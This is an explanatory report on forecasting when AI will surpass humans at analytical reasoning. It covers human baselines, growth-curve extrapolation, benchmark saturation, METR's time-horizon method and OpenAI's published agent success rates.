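# Forecasting When AI Will Surpass Humans at Analytical Reasoning, and How Far Trend Extrapolation Can Be Trusted

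## What is being forecast, and how a trend forecast is made

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when computer systems will reach a stated level of ability. A common question is when AI systems will become better than people at analytical reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from given information by explicit steps. Many forecasters answer by trend extrapolation. They fit a curve to past values of a quantity, such as the scores of successive AI systems on a test, and extend the curve to predict future values. Others reason from the causes of progress or ask experts for their judgement. Published dates differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about what "better than people" means.

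### Analytical reasoning

Mathematics, programming, scientific inference and the assessment of arguments all rely on analytical reasoning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, distinguishes several kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions that are certain if the premises are true. Induction generalises from particular cases, and abduction looks for the likeliest explanation of a set of observations; both can lead to false conclusions even when done correctly. Analogy applies knowledge about one situation to a similar one, and mathematical reasoning covers calculation and algebra. The paper treats problem solving separately because it also involves representing the problem, recalling relevant knowledge, splitting the work into sub-goals and planning. Forecasters include both reasoning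 and problem solving in analytical reasoning, since proving a theorem or writing a program takes more than a single inference.

Tests of this ability in people are much older than the AI forecasts. The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, includes Logical Reasoning questions that measure how well candidates examine and criticise arguments in ordinary language, according to the *Logical Reasoning* page of LSAC, which administers the test. The skills listed on LSAC's preparation site, LawHub, include detecting an argument's assumptions and working out how further evidence would affect the argument.

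The definition excludes perception, movement and social skill, so a forecast about analytical reasoning is narrower than one about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence. AGI is the usual name for AI with the full breadth of human mental ability. Expert surveys use "high-level machine intelligence" to mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

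The definition still has one problem. Burnell and colleagues classify abilities by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how, yet they also say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. A correct answer doesn't show which process produced it. They recommend private test questions because public ones may have been in a system's training data, and this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

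### Why "surpassing humans" has no single date

A system that beats the average adult at algebra may still lose to every professional mathematician, so the date when AI surpasses humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then find the percentage that the AI system outperforms. A system might pass the sample's median or reach its 99th percentile. They hesitate to use the best score in the sample because its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

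Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an earlier scale, "Levels of AGI", which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. It sets thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of *skilled* adults, with a top level for systems that outperform all humans. For theorem proving, the median skilled adult is a much higher standard than the median adult with a secondary education, though "the typical human" could describe either.

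Some definitions require AI to be more capable than any individual person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition assumes that these gaps can be measured, but most analytical work has no agreed scale.

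Human standards can differ widely. Researchers testing programs on Atari video games used to set 100% at a beginner's score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. A program scoring 200% would therefore beat the beginner but fall far short of the typical world record.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions such as "exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks" do not specify the set of tasks, the rule for combining results, or the condition for success. If the rule is an average, excellent programming can make up for poor assessment of arguments. If the system must win on every task, the date depends on when its weakest skill surpasses the human level. The success condition might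 be one correct answer in two attempts or 99 in 100, and a system can meet the easier condition long before the harder one. The definition also needs to specify which tools are allowed. Burnell and colleagues want the human participants to have whatever tools the AI system has.

Even if AI clearly outperforms people on an exam, that may be weak evidence of how well it can do the related job. People who score high on a bar exam tend to have other abilities that a lawyer needs, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees the same link in a machine. The date when AI surpasses lawyers on the exam could therefore be far from the date when it surpasses them at legal practice.

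### The steps of a trend forecast, and what each one assumes

1. Choose a measure. The forecaster needs a quantity with values for several past years: a test score, an index that combines many tests, or the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability). The assumption is that the measure tracks the ability itself, and will go on doing so at values far above any yet seen. AI Futures Project, which relies on such a measure, grants that test results are only a proxy for real-world ability.

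2. Fit a curve. The forecaster assumes that the chosen shape is right and that all the data points belong to one continuous process. A straight line is often the wrong shape. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, notes that test scores do not rise linearly with time, so a line through the near-zero scores of systems that cannot yet do a task may put success decades or centuries too late.

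3. Extend the curve. Here the assumption is that whatever drove past growth will keep driving it in the same way. AI Futures Project names forces that could bend the curve in either direction. Limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow it, and AI systems that speed up AI research could steepen it.

4. Set a finishing line, by turning the human standard into a value on the measure. This takes for granted that such a value exists and that the forecaster knows it. AI Futures Project calls its own choice, the time horizon that would correspond to full automation of coding, a guess. It also considers extrapolating the revenue of AI companies, and concedes that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI.

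5. Read off the date at which the curve crosses the line. The forecaster now treats crossing the line on the measure as the same event as surpassing people at the work, and treats one date as a fair summary of many possible ones. Genewein and colleagues warn that with exponential or faster growth the margins of uncertainty widen so quickly that a mean or median forecast may be of little use to anyone making a decision.

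### Three curves

Most forecasts of AI progress assume the trend has one of three shapes. Here $x$ is the measure, $t$ is time and $x_0$ is the value of $x$ at $t=0$.

Exponential growth follows when a quantity grows in proportion to its present size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx, \qquad x(t) = x_0e^{rt}$$

The constant $r$ is the growth rate. It never changes, so the quantity always takes the same time to double.

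In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity rises. The simplest case replaces $r$ with $kx$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{1}{k(t_s - t)}, \qquad t_s = \frac{1}{kx_0}$$

Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before. If the latest took 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. All the remaining doublings together take only 12 months, and at the end of that time ($t_s$) the formula gives infinity. Genewein and colleagues explain that AI might follow such a path for a while because better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. They add that in finite systems, frictions typically slow growth long before the infinite point, producing an S-shaped curve.

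The standard S-shape is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right), \qquad x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}$$

The curve reaches half its ceiling at time $t_m$, its inflection point, and stops steepening. Early data from a logistic process look exponential because the percentage growth rate, $r(1 - x/K)$, is nearly constant at first. The rate is 99% of $r$ when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling, and 90% of $r$ at 10%. The slowdown becomes hard to miss only around the halfway mark, where the rate has dropped to half of $r$.

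### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the natural logarithm of the exponential formula shows why forecasters like these axes:

$$\ln x = \ln x_0 + rt$$

This is the equation of a straight line with slope $r$. On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line, hyperbolic growth curves upwards away from the line, and logistic growth flattens out. The drawback is that large misses look small. On an axis that runs from 1 to 1,000,000, a point at twice the predicted value sits above the line by only a twentieth of the axis's length.

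The doubling time $T$ follows from the growth rate. By definition the quantity reaches $2x_0$ after time $T$, so

$$2x_0 = x_0e^{rT}, \qquad rT = \ln 2, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{r} \approx \frac{0.693}{r}$$

Sources often give growth as a yearly multiple $g$ instead. Then $r = \ln g$ and $T = \ln 2/\ln g$ years. A quantity that quadruples every year doubles every 6 months, and one that grows tenfold every year doubles about every 3.6 months. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate works for bank interest and fails here. Quadrupling is growth of 300% a year, for which the shortcut gives less than 3 months.)

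### A worked example

Suppose a test measures the longest chain of deductive steps that an AI system gets right half the time. The best system managed 10 steps at the start of 2024 and 160 at the start of 2026. All the numbers here are invented.

The score grew 16-fold in 24 months. Because 16 is $2^4$, it doubled four times, so its doubling time was 6 months. When the ratio is not a whole power of 2, the number of doublings is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of 2 (University of Maryland teaching page, 2007). The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings.

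Now suppose human specialists manage 2,560 steps. That is 16 times the 2026 score, or four more doublings, so the forecast is January 2028.

If specialists can manage 25,600 steps, 10 times the assumed threshold, reaching that level takes about 3.32 more doublings, so the forecast date moves 20 months later. If instead the doubling time is off by a third in either direction, it is 4 or 8 months rather than 6.

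| Doubling time | Specialists manage 2,560 steps | Specialists manage 25,600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 6 months | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| 8 months | September 2028 | November 2030 |

The earliest and latest dates are three and a half years apart, although every forecast starts from the same score in the same month. A tenfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by 3.32 doublings however distant the threshold is, but an error in the doubling time changes the length of the whole wait, so its effect grows with the distance to the threshold.

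The shape of the curve can matter more than either. Two data points are not enough to determine the shape. A simple hyperbola also passes through 10 and 160, and so does a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000. The hyperbola reaches 2,560 in the middle of February 2026, about six weeks after the last data point, while the logistic curve never reaches it. For January 2025, the exponential implies a score of 40, the hyperbola about 19 and the logistic curve about 41. An actual score near 40 from that month would rule out this hyperbola, but few tests are precise enough to distinguish 40 from 41.

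### Reasoning from causes, and expert judgement

A forecaster can also start from the resources a task requires. Erdil, a former researcher at the institute Epoch AI, treats the human brain as proof that certain resources suffice for any mental task people perform. He lists about $10^{15}$ operations per second to run the system, about $10^{24}$ operations to train it (the same rate for about a billion seconds, or 30 years), the data a person encounters while learning, and a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution produced. He argues that AI developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but lack the algorithm, so the forecast depends on how long it will take to find one.

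Erdil thinks trend extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems can already do with some minimal competence, while reasoning from causes works much better for tasks they cannot do at all, because there is no trend to extend. By that rule, extrapolation suits programming better than robotics. But the target in a causal forecast is uncertain too. Erdil reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, using similar reasoning in 1999, estimated the brain's computing power at about $10^{16}$ operations per second, ten times Erdil's own figure. As in the worked example, a factor of 10 equals 3.32 doublings.

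Forecasters usually rely on expert judgement when data are scarce. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, recommends it in its textbook for abilities that no system has yet shown and for questions with no clear set of comparable past cases. Experts can consider factors that aren't in a trend curve, such as whether current methods lack something essential, but it is harder for others to check how they weighed those factors.

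In practice, forecasters mix the methods. The AI Futures Project starts from the trend in METR's time horizon and adds equations for the growth of computing power and the automation of AI research. Some of the numbers in those equations come from data, and the group says the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand to allow for mistakes in the model and factors it leaves out.

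## How AI compares with people at analytical tasks now

AI systems are strongest at analytical tasks whose answers a person or program can check, such as exam questions and formal proofs. They are weaker when success is a matter of judgement. Research involves both kinds of task, and AI companies have published uneven success rates for it.

### Tests with an answer key

Tests for AI systems tend to stop being useful within a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on one of them, MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on subjects from history and law to genetics. When researchers published it in 2020, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no system can legitimately score much above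 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them may be noise. MMLU took about four years to reach saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems.

Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped to write a harder replacement called Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in early 2025. Fortune (2025) describes more than 3,000 questions in hundreds of subjects, from rocket science to analytic philosophy. OpenAI's o1 and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could answer only about 9% of them. The best score at launch was 13.4%, by OpenAI's o3-mini, according to Lee. In February 2025 OpenAI's deep research reached 26.6%, and by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%. (Deep research gathers information and works on a question for 5 to 30 minutes, so some of its lead over o1 may have come from looking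 things up.)

The exam is meant to show when AI can answer questions on any topic better than a world-class expert in that field. This is an odd human standard, because no one is an expert in hundreds of subjects. A system could beat every individual who sat the whole exam and still lose to specialists on their own questions. In April the leading system got more than half of the answers wrong, and Lee guessed that models might begin to saturate the exam within a year or two. Newer models have followed, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon, which Zvi's *AI #195* listed among the recent releases in mid-November 2026.

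Scores also depend on how closely the questions resemble research. OpenAI's FrontierScience test has one set of problems in the style of the science olympiads and another modelled on real research, both written by experts in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the end of 2025, scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set. Both scores are OpenAI's claims about its own model. Any favourable treatment of the model would probably have raised both, so the gap between them is better evidence than either score alone.

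Answers in mathematics can be checked more strictly. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. Zvi, in *AI #196*, a newsletter issue from late November 2026, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If the result stands, AI has helped to solve a problem that had been open since 1859.

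Zvi is a commentator passing on news, so his report alone doesn't verify the result. Lean can check that each step follows from the ones before, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. They can do this without reading all 76,000 lines. A confirmed proof would be strong evidence that people working with AI can surpass people working without it. It would be weaker evidence that AI alone can, because it wouldn't show how much of the reasoning came from Claude and how much from Alpoge.

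### A forecast about argument reasoning

Mathematics and science questions leave out a large part of analytical reasoning, the assessment of arguments in ordinary language. In May 2020, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, opened the question *When will AI out-perform humans on argument reasoning tasks?* (2020). By March 2025, 67 people had made forecasts. Their combined median was 30 March 2026, with a 25% chance of a date before 9 April 2025, a 25% chance of one after 30 May 2028, and a 14% chance of one after the start of 2030.

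The median date, in March 2026, has passed, but that doesn't settle the question, because the forecasters thought a later date was as likely as an earlier one. Metaculus scheduled the question to accept forecasts until 1 January 2027 and to resolve on 1 January 2030.

Strangely, in March 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would pass the test within a few weeks at most. Some may have thought it already had. Others may have entered a forecast years before and never updated it, a common weakness of long-running questions with few participants. Either way, the median from 67 people over five years is weak evidence about when AI would overtake people at this work.

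### Tasks that need judgement

More recent evidence on arguments comes from METR, which publishes time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's evaluation of publicly available models on tasks relevant to AI research. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its earlier collection, including some that depend on judgement. In one, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

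The philosophy result is directly relevant to the Metaculus question, though it concerns one type of argument and Metaculus has its own conditions for resolution. Unlike mathematics, philosophy has no answer key, so any score for judging arguments depends on somebody's opinion. If that opinion comes from human readers, a model that reaches a sound but unusual verdict will lose marks, giving people an advantage unrelated to reasoning.

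The evaluation-design result looks more decisive, because METR's staff design evaluations themselves and know what they could use. But usefulness to METR is a high standard, and a score of zero doesn't show how far AI trails people unless we also know how often a capable outside researcher could meet it.

One likely reason for the weakness is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the method needs a reliable way to recognise success. In programming and mathematics, a program can run the tests or check the answer. Newsroom America explains that success in choosing a research direction is hard to define and slow to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

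Most of the data used for trend extrapolation come from tasks that are easy to check. In an early November assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, but warned that the underlying index measures easily verified work and could exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

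METR has also compared AI with people on an open-ended task with a measurable result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and mid-2026, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

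METR then had six AI models work on the same problem, starting from a record of March 2026 and with up to $10,000 each to spend on computing. It calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model is better value than the person only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer judged that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

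The best models in that test could compete with people on a small budget, about what a person would need for a 1.3% gain. Beyond that, people kept finding improvements more cheaply than the models could. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and doubling it would make every model look better. The models also started from a program that volunteers had been refining for almost two years, so the easy gains were already gone.

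### Success rates inside OpenAI

Tests like these use a fixed set of tasks, but OpenAI has published records of how often AI agents succeed at work its own researchers delegate to them. Agents are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an AI classifier examined past sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

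OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates cover work that agents completed without human help. In the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

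The rates vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. OpenAI reports the rates for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing the software that serves finished models to users. The other two rates in this table come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian report on the same post.

| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
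|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. Between August and October the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of infrastructure-building tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Serving code has the lowest rate in the table, even though programming is supposed to be what AI does best. Performance on self-contained programming exercises is evidently a poor guide to how well AI can change a large system that a company already depends on.

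None of these percentages directly compares agents with OpenAI's staff. The calculation accounts for people only by estimating how long a task would take them. Staff also fail at some tasks, especially badly specified ones, so a rate of 46% doesn't mean agents are 54 points behind them.

The staff told OpenAI that they were still better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing, iXBT reports. They also credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One specialist doubted that people would stay better at choosing ideas. Although the agents often fail, research staff evidently value them highly. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

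In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks only because the definition allows human direction and doesn't require a particular success rate.

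### Do test scores exaggerate performance on real work?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these company records with projections from test scores. He extended METR's time horizons to newer models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI estimates from many tests. Among the models METR had measured, each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success went with a gain of about five ECI points.

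Naam calculates that on real work, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published its own chart with its Gemini Argon model. The projections from test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which works out to almost 9 hours and just over 6 hours. Naam adds that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is more than 100 times too high. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

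Some gap between test results and performance on real work is unsurprising because METR's test tasks differ from real ones in several ways, which METR listed and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program has to be able to score every test task, which limits how open-ended the task can be. No test task involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can shift during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

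The size of the gap is much less certain. Part of it could come from the projection, since the 9-hour and 6-hour figures are estimates from an index. The longest horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours at 80% success, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's 9 minutes. The comparison is loose because Claude Mythos Preview is an older model from a third company, Anthropic, but it suggests that most of the gap doesn't come from the projection.

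The unit of measurement could explain more of the difference. METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own expert staff, OpenAI could record a task that METR rates at nine hours as taking less than one. The true gaps could then be as small as 3 and 4.

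Naam also adjusted OpenAI's number upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He presents Google's 9 minutes without this adjustment, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. He says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
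| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last two rows are calculations. They assume, as METR does for its own tasks, that success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. If $p$ is the success rate and $L$ the task length, then

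$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 L$$

where $b$ measures how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. Placing the tasks in each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale gives $b \approx 0.69$ in March and $b \approx 0.46$ in October. Two points determine this curve exactly, so they can't reveal a bad fit, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks used. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his number includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

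Even so, the curve shows how much the allowance for impossible tasks matters. If one in ten of the tasks was impossible for anyone, agents completed 51% and 39% of the possible ones in October, and the task length at 80% success rises from 16 minutes to 26. The nine-hour projection would then be 20 times too long. If one in five was impossible, the task length rises to 44 minutes, and the projection would be 12 times too long. The larger allowance and a full tenfold difference in expert speed would together almost close the gap at OpenAI, though it would be a coincidence if both were at their maximum.

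The choice of an 80% success rate also affects the claim that the gap is growing. On this rough curve, the task length at 80% success grew by only about 30% between March and October, while the length at 50% success grew 2.6-fold. That is a doubling about every five months, compared with every four months in METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America. So agents may be falling far behind the projections in reliability on short tasks while nearly keeping pace on longer tasks that they complete half the time.

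OpenAI itself warns, as iXBT reports, that researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved, which complicates all of these trends. Based on the success rates by kind of task, the overall rate would be 38.5% if a quarter of delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code. It would be 52% with an even split, even if the agents had not improved at either. About 43% of all the tasks would have to move from serving code to monitoring to produce the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. OpenAI found that monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table, grew notably between January and August.

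The mix of tasks may also have shifted the other way, toward harder work. The same September post describes staff delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. If researchers now give agents harder problems of the same nominal length, the success rate understates how much the agents have improved. This might explain why reliability on short tasks has hardly changed, which would weaken Naam's argument that real progress is slow. OpenAI could settle this by giving each new model the same set of real tasks, or by publishing monthly success rates for each kind of work.

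Other omissions favour Naam. Researchers presumably avoid delegating work they expect an agent to get wrong, so the published rates are probably higher than agents would achieve across all of OpenAI's research. High-level planning, for instance, made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. However, his comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not released similar data.

Naam is therefore probably right that test scores overstate what agents can do reliably in real research, but his multiples of 33 and 41 are nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. If time horizons double every four months, a threefold gap delays a forecast date by about 6 months and a 41-fold gap delays it by about 21 months. The delay is longer if performance on real work is also improving more slowly, as Naam believes.

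## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

Trend forecasts of AI ability usually use METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin notes in his critique of it. Forecasters like that a horizon is a length of human working time, whereas most test scores are percentages of a particular set of questions. METR can't observe a horizon directly, so it estimates one from a few hundred tasks with a statistical model, and it has changed both the tasks and the model since 2025.

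### From tasks to a horizon

METR's January 2026 collection, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six are very short, 157 come from the HCAST set, and five are AI research problems from the RE-Bench set. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as examples.

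METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It recruits software engineers and times their attempts, typically about four per task. It excludes failed attempts and combines the successful times with a geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ values. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7, because the geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, in some cases because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate.

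Each AI system attempts each task too, typically eight times. METR records whether the system passed, not how long it took. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 12 hours. AI systems usually finish much faster than a person would.

For each system METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people time $t$. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. Because a system that passes one task will often pass others like it, METR sorts the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four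 unrelated tasks.

To get a margin of error, METR's program randomly samples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats at each step, and fits the curve again. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

The last step is the well-known chart, which plots each system's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the earlier calculations don't use release dates. The roughly straight line on the chart is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of METR's method.

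### Horizons at other success rates

Solving the formula for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR puts the 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. The 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. At $p = 0.8$ the bracket equals one quarter, so

$$70 = 719\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(719/70)} \approx 0.6$$

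With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. (The rough curve for OpenAI's real research tasks in October had a slope of about 0.66 in these units, so success there falls off with length almost as gradually.)

At 95% the bracket is 1/19, and the formula gives a horizon of about 5 minutes. At 99% it gives about 20 seconds. It seems paradoxical that a system could do half of all 12-hour tasks but not be trusted with a 6-minute one, and the result is partly an artefact of using a curve with only two adjustable numbers. The horizons at 50% and 80% determine the 95% horizon, regardless of how the system actually performs on short tasks.

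The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement either. One of the method's main authors explained for METR that if a system gets better at the long tasks it passes 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can fall. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

Failures on trivial tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail them, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter along its whole length. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. If the new horizons were exactly 9 hours and 2 hours, the 95% horizon would be 22 minutes instead of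 5. Opus 4.6 did fail some easy tasks, so the unreliability is real, but these data can't establish the task length at which its success rate drops below 95%.

A METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and that almost none of them could be broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could pass more than 98% of them, and every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

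### The series from 2019 to November 2026

In its original paper, published in March 2025, METR used about 170 tasks and covered systems going back to GPT-2, from 2019. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best systems, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months. Lee gives rounded values for some of the leading systems before and after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

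| System | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR changed the tasks between the last two of these. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged the collection by 34% and raised the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the newest systems. METR also calculated doubling times of 196 days for systems since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The four-month doubling time that Newsroom America attributes to the original plot is close to the figure since 2023 and much shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper.

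The forecast depends heavily on the choice of starting year. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 3.8 doublings, which would take about two years, 16 months or 11 months at the three rates. The 2025 paper's extrapolation reached a one-month horizon in 2030.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its program, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too flat. Flat curves tend to overstate the 50% horizons of strong systems and understate those of weak ones, so the mistake had made growth look a little faster than it was. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%; Opus 4.6's horizon had been 14.5 hours before the fix. A 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the 89-day rate.

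Noise was a bigger problem by then. In late 2025, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 the interval ran from 5 hours to 66 hours, according to Lee, who quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The ends of the Opus 4.6 interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest in the collection. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was added in May 2026, and warns that higher measurements are unreliable on those tasks.

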